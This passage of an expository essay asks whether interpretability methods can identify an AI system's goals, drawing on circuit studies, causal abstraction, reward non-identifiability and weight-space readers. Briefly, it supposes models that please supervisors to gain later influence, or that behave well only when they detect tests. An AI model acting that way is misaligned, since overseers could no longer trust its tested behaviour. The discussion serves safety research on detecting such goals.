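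The overlap of 78% is weaker evidence, because some parts of a network may be necessary for almost everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested five models on six tasks, including addition, logic and exam questions. They used two methods to find each task's circuit, a set of attention heads and MLP blocks (the other main type of layer in a transformer). With one method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were entire MLP blocks.

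Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific. Removing a task's own circuit did 29.4 points more damage with the first method and 26.8 with the second. However, the important neurons varied between examples of the same task. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for one example also mattered in at least half of the examples. The choice of method also had a large effect. On a scale where 1 means identical, the two methods' circuits of heads and blocks for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A figure for how much two tasks share therefore means little without knowing the method and the size of the parts.

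*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that a head shared by two tasks often produces a different output for each. Conversely, *Weight Patching* (2026) found that six instruction-following tasks divided the work between heads and neurons in much the same way but shared few of their most important heads and neurons.

Brains seem to reuse their parts too. Anderson (2010), in *Neural reuse*, reviewed 1,469 brain-scanning experiments in eleven areas, including vision, language, emotion and mathematics. A typical region of the cortex was active in nine of the eleven. He argues that each region has a basic operation, its "working", that stays much the same across its many "uses". Language and mathematics, for example, differed less in which regions were active than in which regions were active together.

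Each region in a brain scan contains many neurons, so two tasks might use different neurons in the same region. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, avoided this problem by recording individual neurons in two monkeys. In one task, the monkeys had to look to the lower right if a picture was red and to the upper left if it was green. In another, red meant upper right and green meant lower left. A classifier trained on activity in the prefrontal cortex during one task could also identify the color during the other, so the two tasks shared a color signal. The monkeys had to work out which task they were doing, and their neurons also carried a signal of which one they believed it was. The color signal led to different eye movements depending on this belief, so a researcher could not have predicted where a monkey would look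 from the color signal alone.

Naming a color and looking to the upper right are tasks rather than lasting goals. But if a network reuses parts for such different tasks, it can presumably reuse them for different goals too.

### One means to several ends

Three language models could share a routine that predicts which answer a supervisor would rate most highly and then gives that answer. The first model's goal is approval itself. The second model's goal is to gain influence later by earning the supervisor's trust. The third model's goal is to be honestly helpful, and it relies on the routine because high ratings usually go to helpful answers. As long as the supervisor rewards honest help, the three models may behave identically.

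Rajcic and Søgaard raise the same problem about animals. A mouse might eat a piece of cheese because it is hungry or to keep other mice from getting the cheese, and we can't tell which from its jaw movements. The difference is in what starts the eating, which should be a hunger signal if the mouse is hungry and a representation of rival mice if it is keeping the cheese from them.

The three language models should also differ upstream of their shared routine. In the approval seeker, the predicted rating is the end of the matter, and no further prediction affects whether the model tries to please. In the influence seeker, the routine should depend on a prediction about what high ratings will lead to. The honest helper needs an estimate of what would actually help the supervisor, and this estimate must be able to override the routine when the two conflict. If researchers could find and edit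 these representations, they should see the following:

| What the edited model believes | Approval seeker | Influence seeker | Honest helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings have no later consequences | Still tries to please | Stops trying to please | Still helps |
| Nobody will see or rate the answer | Stops trying to please | Stops trying to please | Still helps |
| The supervisor would rate a comforting falsehood highest | Gives the falsehood | Gives the falsehood | Tells the truth |

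No single row separates all three models, but the first and third together do. Editing a model's belief directly is a better test than stating the belief in the prompt, because an influence seeker that reads "your ratings have no later consequences" may suspect a trick and keep pleasing the supervisor.

These predictions assume that the model uses its goal whenever it runs the routine, but it may not. Wentworth remarks that people mostly "operate out of cache", following stored habits without planning toward anything. If pleasing the supervisor always served the influence seeker's goal during training, the model might learn to do it automatically. In an ordinary conversation, researchers would then find the same habit in all three models and nothing upstream of it that distinguishes them. They would be more likely to find the goal in a situation the habit doesn't cover, such as an unexpected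 offer of influence that would displease the supervisor.

### Maximizing a reward or minimizing its opposite

A more radical problem is that the same behavior can fit exactly opposite goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by two things. Its reward function, R, gives a number to every action in every situation. Its planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, π, and includes all of the agent's skills and biases. The pair fits the agent if

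p(R) = π.

An observer sees only the policy. Suppose that a mouse always steps toward the cheese, and consider two reward functions:

| | Step toward the cheese | Step away |
|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 0 |
| −R | −1 | 0 |

A planner that picks the action with the highest number in R steps toward the cheese, because 1 is greater than 0. So does a planner that picks the action with the lowest number in −R, because −1 is less than 0. The mouse could therefore like cheese and plan competently, or dislike cheese and always pick the worst action by its own standards.

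The same trick works for any agent. For every planner p, there is a reversed planner, −p, that changes the sign of each reward and then does what p would do. Reversing both the planner and the reward gives

−p(−R) = p(R) = π,

because the two changes of sign cancel out. In fact, any reward function at all fits any policy, given a strange enough planner. This matters for an assistant that tries to serve a person after watching how the person behaves. For every policy the assistant might adopt, some possible reward function makes the result at least half as bad as the worst possible result.

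An obvious solution is to prefer the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They consider programming languages in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code, and they prove two results:

- The reversed pair (−p, −R) is about as simple as the original pair (p, R).
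- Some absurd pairs are about as simple as the simplest pair that fits the policy. In one of them, the planner follows the policy whatever the rewards are, and every reward is zero. In another, the agent gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else.

The short proof of the second result starts with the simplest pair that fits. Running that pair's planner gives the policy, and a little extra code then turns the policy into one of the absurd pairs. The planner that ignores rewards is much like the table-driven agent in the cheese maze.

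They also conjecture, without proof, that the pair people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the simplest pairs. They point out that humans have many biases and disagree about what is rational, which is good evidence that a reasonable account of human preferences would be complicated. But human behavior is complicated too, and such an account might still be the shortest way to produce it. The problem of the reversed pair remains either way, because its proof does not depend on the conjecture.

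### Can internal evidence fix the sign?

A researcher who looks inside the mouse's network might find the number 1 attached to stepping toward the cheese. The researcher can't tell from this number alone whether the mouse seeks the cheese, because, as Abel and Ho argue, a reward number has no meaning until someone connects it to a preference about how to behave. Another network might attach −1 to the same step and always choose the step with the lowest number. The researcher therefore has to find out how the network uses the number, for example by raising the number for stepping away and watching whether the mouse then steps away.

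For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, this experiment is enough to identify the goal. If a goal is what a system's behavior is organized to bring about, both networks have the goal of reaching the cheese and differ only in the form that goal takes. Describing one of them as averse to cheese but always wrong about how to avoid it adds nothing to the explanation.

The sign matters more when an agent may have a fault. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese in most mazes but runs away from it in blue ones. This behavior is consistent with disliking cheese in blue mazes, but also with liking cheese everywhere and having a faulty connection that reverses the number's sign just before the mouse moves.

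Evidence from inside the network could help distinguish a fault from a preference if several parts of the network use the same number. One part might plan routes toward squares with high numbers, and another might strengthen any habit that led to a high number. If both still did so in blue mazes, and only the last step before the move selected the lowest number, a fault would be the better explanation. But if the last step were the only part that used the number, there would be little reason to call its behavior in blue mazes a fault rather than a preference.

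To fix the sign, the evidence therefore has to show that the network ranks outcomes in a way that does not depend on the disputed choice. Even then, we must assume that the parts that agree are working properly and the part that disagrees is not. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions about what counts as roughly rational "normative assumptions", and they argue that people must share some of these to agree about one another's preferences as often as they do.

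### The yellow-seeking mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. In their view, the mouse can have the goal of finding cheese without representing cheese. They compare the mouse to an astronaut who thinks she is flying to the Evening Star and learns from an astronomer that she is going to Venus. They conclude that an agent's surroundings partly define its goal. This is a form of externalism, the view that what a mental state is about depends partly on things outside the head.

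If they are right, two mice with identical networks can have different goals. One might live where the only yellow things are pieces of cheese, and the other where the only yellow things are lemons. The same mechanism would then carry the goal of finding cheese in the first mouse and finding lemons in the second, and nobody could discover the difference by comparing their networks.

Philosophers have debated a similar question about what a frog is trying to catch. A frog has nerve cells that respond to small, dark, moving things, and it flicks out its tongue to catch them. In a pond these are usually flies, but the frog will also snap at a pellet that an experimenter moves past it. Its goal could be to catch flies, food, or anything small, dark and moving, and its cells and tongue would work the same way in each case.

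Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander both explain what the frog's signal means by what evolution selected the frog's mechanisms to do. Millikan starts from the systems that use the signal. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors survive only when it brought food to the stomach, so she holds that the signal means frog food and that a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. Neander starts from the cells that produce the signal. Evolution selected them for responding to a certain size, darkness and movement, so she holds that the signal means something small, dark and moving. On her account, the frog has represented the pellet correctly, although it won't get a meal. The signal would be wrong if damaged cells produced it in response to something large and still.

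Training can take the place of evolution in this argument. Suppose that training strengthened the mouse's attraction to yellow things because they were usually cheese. An account like Millikan's then suggests that the mouse is seeking cheese, and one like Neander's that it is seeking something yellow. The mouse that Langosco and colleagues trained is a harder case for Millikan's approach. It learned to go to the top-right corner because the cheese was always near there, and in some new mazes it walks past a path to the cheese to reach that corner. One could still say that it goes to the corner for the sake of cheese, so a goal assigned from training history may be a poor guide to what an agent will do next.

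This supports the internalist, who holds that an agent's goal depends only on what is inside it. The mouse's next move depends on its current network and what it sees. Its training affects that move only through the weights it produced. If a random process produced a network with the same weights, the new mouse would make the same moves. It would have no training history, so an account based only on that history would imply that it has no goal. The internalist says that both mice are seeking something yellow and that their surroundings determine only what they find.

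Suppose an experimenter puts a lemon and a piece of white cheese in the maze. The externalist and the internalist can both predict that the mouse will go to the lemon, but they disagree about whether it has made a mistake. What it does next may help to settle this. If it tastes the lemon, leaves and becomes less attracted to yellow things, then something in its network distinguishes lemons from cheese, and the mouse was using yellow only as a clue. Even an internalist could then agree that it was looking for cheese, or at least for something that tastes like cheese. If it stays with the lemon and keeps seeking yellow things, only its history and surroundings connect its goal with cheese.

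The internalist description is more useful for predicting where the mouse will go in a new maze. But researchers who had only the network, and not the mazes it was trained in, might never learn that its yellow targets were usually cheese.

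## How many explanations fit one network

Several incompatible explanations of how a mouse's network works can pass the same tests, so even a researcher who knows the mouse's surroundings and history may not be able to settle on one. Identifiability means that the evidence and the accepted criteria leave exactly one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for identifiability in networks small enough to check exhaustively and rarely found it.

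### Two routes to an explanation

The circuit-first route begins with a search for a small part of the network that can do the job on its own. Researchers delete everything else, run what remains and calculate its circuit error, which is the share of inputs on which its answer differs from the full network's:

circuit error = 1 − (inputs on which the circuit and the network agree ÷ all inputs tested)

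A circuit that agrees with the network on 97 of 100 inputs has an error of 0.03. The researchers then interpret the circuit by working out what each of its neurons computes.

In the algorithm-first route, researchers guess what steps the network follows, then look for the parts that carry them out. They test the guess with interchange interventions, copying an internal state from a run on one input into a run on another. They make the same change in the algorithm and check whether the network's output changes in the same way as the algorithm's. Mini and colleagues did something similar when they swapped the cheese channels between two mazes.

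The function XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An algorithm can compute it by working out two facts, "at least one input is 1" and "not both inputs are 1", and answering 1 if both are true. A researcher who thinks that a certain neuron represents "at least one" can test this by copying the neuron's activation from one run of the network into another. "At least one" is false for the inputs 0 and 0 and true for 0 and 1. Copying its value from the second case into the first changes the algorithm's answer from 0 to 1, because "not both" is already true, so copying the neuron's activation in the same way should change the network's answer to 1. Copying it into a run on 1 and 1 should not change the answer, because "not both" is still false. The four possible inputs give 4 × 4 = 16 such pairs of runs, and the share on which the network and the algorithm agree is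 the interchange intervention accuracy.

If they agree for every such change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network:

τ(network after change i) = algorithm after change ω(i)

Here τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) recommends this theory as a common language for research on networks, which should help researchers avoid "just-so" stories unrelated to a network's internal workings.

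### Thousands of explanations for XOR

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They tried every possible circuit and found 85 with zero error. For each circuit, they then counted the ways to label its neurons with logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that matched the activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to place them in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

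They repeated the searches on networks trained to compute various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect placement. The circuit counts are too low because the researchers left out the larger circuits to keep the search manageable.

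Networks had fewer explanations as the number of gates they learned at once rose from one to four, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. The number of explanations did not change significantly after that. This offers some hope that large models, which have to do many things, also have fewer explanations. But in a bigger network trained to tell images of handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output.

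Many of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another small XOR network. In some of them, a neuron receives the signals "the inputs are not both 1" and "neither input is 1". The neuron could be an "or" gate or could copy the first signal. These two gates differ only if "neither" is true while "not both" is false, which can't happen. Other interpretations differ in the threshold that separates low activation from high. The same neuron can be labeled "not both" or "neither" depending on the threshold, because it has three levels of activation and a label with two values has to group two of them together.

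The algorithm-first search of this network tested 56 formulas for XOR, and four fit. Two of the four use the same neurons with opposite labels, such as "at least one" in place of "neither". But some of the disagreement among the four is real, since either of two neurons can serve as "at least one". Although the criteria don't single out one formula, they are still useful because they rejected the other 52.

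### Alternatives in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found similar variety in GPT-2 on the task of choosing between names such as Mary and John. They searched for a circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both got every answer right. They shared 96 connections, a 4.1% overlap, which is close to what chance would produce. Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop speaking of *the* mechanism for a task.

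When the researchers deleted either circuit in the same experiment, accuracy fell to about 46%, roughly what guessing between two names would give, even though the remaining network still included more than 90% of the other circuit's connections. The circuits are therefore not independent, and what a set of connections does depends on which others are active. A search that can choose any connections might put together a circuit that works in isolation but that the full network does not rely on.

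Different circuits can also implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits from five language models on a simple copying task, using words that were common or rare in the training data. The circuits had different connections, but those found with common words mostly worked on rare words too, and vice versa. In four of the five models, a core shared by most word groups was enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, the researchers trained small networks to follow two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the choices researchers make in their analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test whether two circuits do the same thing, because they can't infer it from how much the circuits overlap.

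Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, counted alternatives among the 4,096 subsets of each 12-neuron group. The questions took two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. In 28 cases across three models, copying the group's activations from a run on the first step alone made the model prefer the intermediate answer (Simba in this example). In 17 of these cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce this effect. This was true in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident of the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs a new test.

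### Putnam's rock and Chalmers's reply

In 1988 Putnam, who had once defined mental states by tables of rules, argued that such definitions exclude almost nothing. Every ordinary physical system, he claimed, implements every finite automaton, which is a machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the proof. Take an automaton that alternates between states A and B, and a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because outside radiation keeps changing it. Call its states in the seven successive minutes s1 to s7, and define

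a = s1 or s3 or s5 or s7

b = s2 or s4 or s6.

The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the automaton goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. The same method works for any automaton without inputs. For automata with inputs and outputs, Putnam argued that anything with the right inputs and outputs implements them. Functionalism would then amount to behaviorism, because any system that behaved correctly would have the right internal organization.

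Chalmers replied that implementation requires the right counterfactual structure. The rock would have to go to b whenever it was in a, even if somebody had just moved it into the sun, so one transition from a to b that afternoon isn't enough. It would also have to make the automaton's other transitions, which didn't occur in those seven minutes, if the conditions for them arose. Putnam's construction doesn't ensure either of these.

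However, Chalmers found that counterfactuals alone don't solve the problem. For example, a simple device might answer 0 to every input, while an automaton checks whether each number is prime but also answers 0 either way. If the simple device is given a dial and a memory that records every input, each history of inputs leaves it in a different state. Its states can then be matched to those of the prime checker so that all the counterfactuals are true.

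Chalmers therefore required the states to have parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the system must respond correctly to every combination of the parts' values. A system that met this requirement by keeping records would need every part to record the state of every other part at each step. With only three parts, the records would become about 5 × 10^47 times longer in 100 steps and soon outgrow the known universe. Chalmers admitted that such a system would still meet his definition if it could exist, and that requiring separate regions may be too strict.

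In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defended a weaker version of Putnam's claim, in which every open system implements, over a limited period, the sequence of states in one run of a program. A record of one run is not enough to predict what a network will do next.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Interchange interventions test what a network would do if some of its parts were in different states, which seems to be what Chalmers asked for. But in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without limits on how researchers translate between a network and an algorithm, almost any network matches almost any algorithm for its task. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe this as an even stronger version of the kind of argument Putnam made.

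Since a network can spread a feature over many neurons, researchers usually don't swap single neurons. They translate a layer's activations into a new set of numbers, swap some of those numbers and translate back. The translation is often a rotation, which amounts to reading the activations along new directions, but the definition of causal abstraction allows much more complicated translations. The theorem assumes the following:

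- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all sentences can.
- Every input produces a different pattern of activations in each layer, so no information about the input is lost.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps, in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers for the task.

Under these conditions, a translation can work like a lookup table. It can identify the input from the activations and assign the value the algorithm would have computed at that step. After a swap, it can choose activations that lead to the output the algorithm would produce, so the translation itself is carrying out the algorithm. The trick resembles the one with Chalmers's simple device, since both depend on a complete record of the input.

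Sutter and colleagues also showed that this can happen in practice. They used language models with 31 million to 410 million weights and an algorithm that chooses between two names by checking the order in which they appear. When the translation was flexible (itself a small neural network), the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size, although these had random weights and could not do the task. In a small network trained to compare pairs of objects, certain steps seemed easy to find in the early layers but not in the third when the translation was a rotation. This difference disappeared with flexible translations, so the apparent location of a step depended on the kind of translation.

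### Restrictions that help

The simplest way to block the result is to allow only rotations. In the largest language model, the match under rotations improved roughly in step with the model's ability and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained, whereas the flexible translation matched almost perfectly from the start. But rotations can't separate the symbols in some small networks that Geiger and colleagues describe. These networks store a sequence of symbols in onion-like layers, with the size of the activations marking each symbol's position. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a translation may be.

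Another restriction requires the translation to work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues fitted a flexible translation with one set of names, and it failed on others, as a lookup table would. Geiger and colleagues argue that this kind of generalization is what makes an explanation useful. Suppose a child sees two shapes and two faces, and can say whether both pairs match or both don't. If she judges each pair and compares the judgments, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, in which variables located with rotations helped to predict how models would do on altered versions of a task.

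A third safeguard is to run the same search on an untrained network. If the search finds the algorithm there too, the algorithm probably comes from the translation.

Under these restrictions, not every explanation fits, but more than one may still fit. Méloux and colleagues used very simple translations, with thresholds on small groups of neurons, and still found many explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more optimistic in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hold that a network contains its own explanation of its behavior, and that researchers should match its intermediate steps as well as its outputs. That is a good reason not to rely on circuit error alone. But comparing an algorithm's steps with activations requires a translation, so researchers must still decide which translations to allow.

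### From logic gates to goals

The theorem can make it hard to tell whether a network represents a goal or has it only tacitly. If a network has memorized a table of moves for the cheese maze and meets the theorem's conditions, an unrestricted translation can match it perfectly to a planner with a slot for the cheese's location. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the network represents the goal explicitly, and might not discover the mistake until a wall was added to the maze.

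The theorem does not allow researchers to attribute any goal they like, since the algorithm must still produce the network's behavior on the inputs under study. The trouble is that different goals can produce the same behavior on those inputs. Méloux and colleagues could test XOR on all four of its inputs, but nobody can test an agent in every situation. Suppose a maze has a left arm and a right arm, and the cheese was always in the same arm as a certain corner during training:

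| Cheese | Corner | Cheese-seeker goes | Corner-seeker goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Left | Left |
| Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Left | Right | Left | Right |
| Right | Left | Right | Left |

Both explanations have zero error on the training mazes (the top two rows). The impossible combination in the XOR circuit could never cause unexpected behavior, but the cases in the bottom two rows can easily occur after training.

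The most direct test is to build a maze like the one in the third row. If different neurons track the cheese and the corner, an intervention can also tell a cheese-seeker from a corner-seeker. The researcher runs the network with both the cheese and the corner on the left, and copies in only the cheese neuron's activation from a run with both on the right. A cheese-seeker should now turn right, and a corner-seeker still turn left. But this puts the network in a state that never arose in training, and Méloux and colleagues note a dispute over whether such interventions can activate normally dormant pathways. It is safer to check the result in a real maze as well.

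Two explanations of a network can differ about its mechanism and still assign it the same goal. For example, they may place the record of the cheese in different neurons, or differ about whether the network plans forward from the mouse or backward from the cheese. If they assign it different targets, they usually predict different behavior in some situation. There are exceptions, such as competent pursuit of a reward and incompetent pursuit of its opposite, which predict the same behavior in every situation.

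Two explanations based on different goals may also both be true. Chalmers accepted that one system can implement several automata at once, as a computer can run several programs, and thought a single machine might therefore have two minds. The philosopher Oron Shagrir argues that cases of simultaneous implementation undermine the idea that the right computation is enough for a mind. It is less strange for one network to have two goals. The real maze agent went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others, so its network may contain a mechanism for each.

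### When several explanations are enough

Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control a network. In physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. Similarly, someone who only wants to redirect the mouse in familiar mazes may not care which of two neurons an explanation names, as long as the intervention works.

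How well this reply works depends on what people need to predict. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers almost always want to understand more than the behavior they have already observed, including what a system will do in new situations and after further training. Explanations that fit the observed behavior equally well can differ in how useful they are for these predictions. For example, the planner and the memorized table behave identically in the original maze, but the planner should be much easier to retrain to seek water.

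The pragmatic reply is weakest when rival explanations disagree only about situations that researchers can't easily create. A language model that is helpful in every test might have the goal of being helpful or the goal of passing tests. Both explanations predict the same answers whenever the model believes it is being tested, and a capable model may recognize a test even when researchers try to disguise it. Researchers could try to edit this belief directly. If they can't find it, or can't tell whether the edit worked, they can still plan for both possibilities, which means supervising the model more closely outside the tests.

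## Recognizing the same goal in differently built networks

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that probes can't recognize one network's goal in other networks, because networks can carry the same goal in radically different ways. Their evidence is the experiment in which probes failed to identify, from the raw weights of up to 1,000 linear networks, which of two sorting tasks each had learned. Each task used points from a different pair of clouds that a straight line could separate, so every network could master its task.

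Nonlinear probes failed as badly as linear ones. Rajcic and Søgaard admit that the probes might be at fault, but they suspect the probes failed because goals have no unique "keys" in a network's weights.

A simpler explanation is that many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function, so a probe that reads raw weights has to learn to ignore the differences between them.

### Different weights, same function

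Suppose a linear network has two inputs, x and y, and one hidden unit. The input weights are 1 and 2, and the output weight is 3. The hidden unit computes x + 2y, so the output is 3(x + 2y) = 3x + 6y. A second network has input weights of −3 and −6 and an output weight of −1. Its output is −1 × (−3x − 6y), which is also 3x + 6y. Both networks give the same output for every input, although all three weights differ.

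Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey changes of this kind, which they call symmetries, in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. In most networks, one can reorder the units in a hidden layer, as long as each unit keeps its own connections. Some networks also allow changes of sign. For example, many networks use the function tanh, for which tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). If one reverses the signs of all the weights into and out of a tanh unit, the two reversals cancel.

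These changes can be made in any combination. A layer of four tanh units has 4! = 24 orders and 2⁴ = 16 combinations of signs, so it has 24 × 16 = 384 equivalent versions. With ten units there are about 3.7 billion. A linear network has infinitely many, because one can also rescale its hidden units or mix them together, as long as the next layer undoes the change.

This could make a linear probe fail. The weights (1, 2, 3) in the first network compute the same function as (−1, −2, −3), and a random starting point makes the two versions equally likely. A linear probe multiplies each weight by a fixed number, adds the results and chooses a task by the sign of the total. Reversing every weight reverses that sign, so the probe gives opposite answers for the two versions and its accuracy is exactly 50%. Adding a constant to the total helps only if one task tends to produce larger weights than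 the other.

A probe that first multiplied each input weight by the output weight would avoid this problem, because it would get (3, 6) for both versions. For a network with several hidden units, the probe would have to do this for each unit and add the results. A nonlinear probe could in principle learn to do that, but Rajcic and Søgaard's probes would have had to learn it from at most 1,000 examples.

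Whether this explains their result depends on the design of the networks. They call the networks linear and feed-forward but don't give the number of layers or hidden units. If the networks had a hidden layer, symmetries could account for the failure of both kinds of probe. If they didn't, there were no hidden units to reorder, and the weights gave the separating line directly. Two tasks with clearly different lines should then have been easy to tell apart, and the failure would need another explanation. Perhaps the same line served for both tasks. For example, a vertical line through zero separates clouds centered at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), but it also separates clouds centered at (−3, 1) and (3, 1), so networks that learned these two tasks could be identical.

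The symmetry explanation is therefore a conjecture, but it would be easy to test by running every network on the same 100 points and training a probe on the outputs instead of the weights. If this probe identified the task, the weights must have contained the information.

Success would also make the experiment less relevant to multiple realizability. Reordering units or reversing their signs does not create a different mechanism, so the experiment would have shown only that one mechanism can be written down in many ways. That makes recognizing a shared goal much less difficult than it would be if the goal had many mechanisms.

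Sorting points is also a doubtful example of a goal. The networks have a goal in Marr's sense, as a cash register does, but each one gives a single answer and stops. It never has to choose between routes to an outcome or get around an obstacle. Agents that had learned to seek either cheese or water in the same mazes would have been a better test.

### Readers built to ignore the differences

Other researchers have designed networks that take another network's weights as input and respect that network's symmetries. *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2023) presents one for simple layered networks. Its layers rely heavily on sums and averages over the input network's units. These don't depend on order, so reordering the units can't change the final answer.

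To test it, they trained thousands of small networks to store one picture each, starting every network from its own random weights. Each network takes the position of a point in its picture and outputs the brightness there. The reader then had to identify what the picture showed from the weights alone, without running the network. There were ten categories, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

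| Type of reader | Handwritten digits | Items of clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.55% | 19.91% |
| Ordinary network, trained on reordered copies too | 29.26% | 22.76% |
| Ordinary network, after lining up the units | 58.98% | 47.79% |
| Network that respects reordering | 85.71% | 67.06% |

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals*, found an even larger gap with a closely related design. Their best reader identified 92.9% of the digits, compared with 14.5% for an ordinary network. On networks that stored three-dimensional shapes, the figures were 88.7% and 25.4%. The ordinary networks had trouble fitting even their training examples.

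These results weaken the case for concluding that information is missing when a probe fails to find it. The ordinary readers were nonlinear, like some of Rajcic and Søgaard's probes, and did only slightly better than guessing. But the weights contained the picture, and a better-designed reader could recognize it.

Navon and colleagues also proved that their design can approximate the network's output for any input within a fixed range. Under some further conditions, it can approximate any property of the network's function that doesn't jump when the function changes slightly. If having a goal just means behaving in a certain way, as Dennett holds, then a system with this design could in principle recognize goals in the networks it was built for.

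On Fodor's account, knowing what function a network computes isn't enough to identify its goal, because the planner in the cheese maze and the table copied from it compute the same function. A method that reads the weights but ignores the order of the neurons could still tell them apart, because reordering neurons can't turn a table into a planner. Such a method ignores only differences that are irrelevant on every account of goals.

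Navon and colleagues' 2023 reader had to be tailored to networks of one particular size and shape. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) removed this limit for transformers. It represents a language model as a graph of units joined by weighted connections, so one reader can process models with different numbers of layers, units and attention heads.

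Transformers also have symmetries that simpler networks lack. Each attention head uses two sets of weights, called queries and keys, only through their product. If each set were a single number, 2 and 6 would have the same effect as 3 and 4. The order of the heads within a layer also makes no difference. Wolanowsky and colleagues added links to the graph so that their reader treats all these versions of a model alike, though they note that some other symmetries remain.

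In tests on collections of small language models, the reader had to predict the mix of texts a model had learned from, detect whether the model had been fine-tuned, and find the weights that fine-tuning had changed. Compared with earlier graph-based readers, it reduced the error in the predicted mix by 25% and halved the error in locating the changed weights.

This is progress toward reading differently built networks, but all three tests concern a model's history. An agent's training can be a poor guide to its goal, as the mouse that learned to go to the corner shows. A reader for goals would need many example networks whose goals researchers had already established by some other means.

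### Probes for goal-directedness

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, used examples in this way. They did not try to distinguish one goal from another. They wanted to measure how goal-directed a system is, whatever its goal. Their definition compares two ways of producing a policy. One chooses an action at random for each situation. The other chooses a reward function at random and then finds a policy that is nearly the best for it. A policy is goal-directed to the extent that the second method is more likely to produce it:

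G = P(policy | random rewards) ÷ P(policy | random actions)

If a classifier is trained on equal numbers of both kinds of policy, its output gives an estimate of G. For example, if it assigns a policy an 80% chance of coming from random rewards, the estimate is G = 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4.

This measure matched some common intuitions in small artificial environments, where policies that moved around and kept many options open tended to score higher than policies that stayed in one place. Another version of the measure compares policies for sparse rewards, which are close to zero in most situations, with policies for rewards that vary everywhere, because an agent with sparse rewards should have to look further ahead.

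Xu and Rivera adapted this version to Llama-2-7B, a language model. They fine-tuned some copies on math problems in the usual way, with corrections based on every token (a word or part of a word), and others with corrections based on only one random token in each text. A probe trained on activations from these copies could also tell the two kinds apart among copies fine-tuned on a different set of math problems, with an accuracy above 70%. Copies corrected on ten tokens per text scored between the other two groups.

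It is doubtful that this probe measures goal-directedness. A correction based on one random token is, on average, much the same as one based on all the tokens, but noisier. Both groups of copies were therefore learning to do the same thing, and the probe may have detected the effects of noise. Xu and Rivera acknowledge a similar worry, that the probe may have learned to recognize their fine-tuning process.

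The experiment also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, because all the copies came from one original network and a given activation probably had much the same role in each. In two networks trained from different random weights, activations at the same position may come from units with unrelated functions. Xu and Rivera did not test their probe on other types of model.

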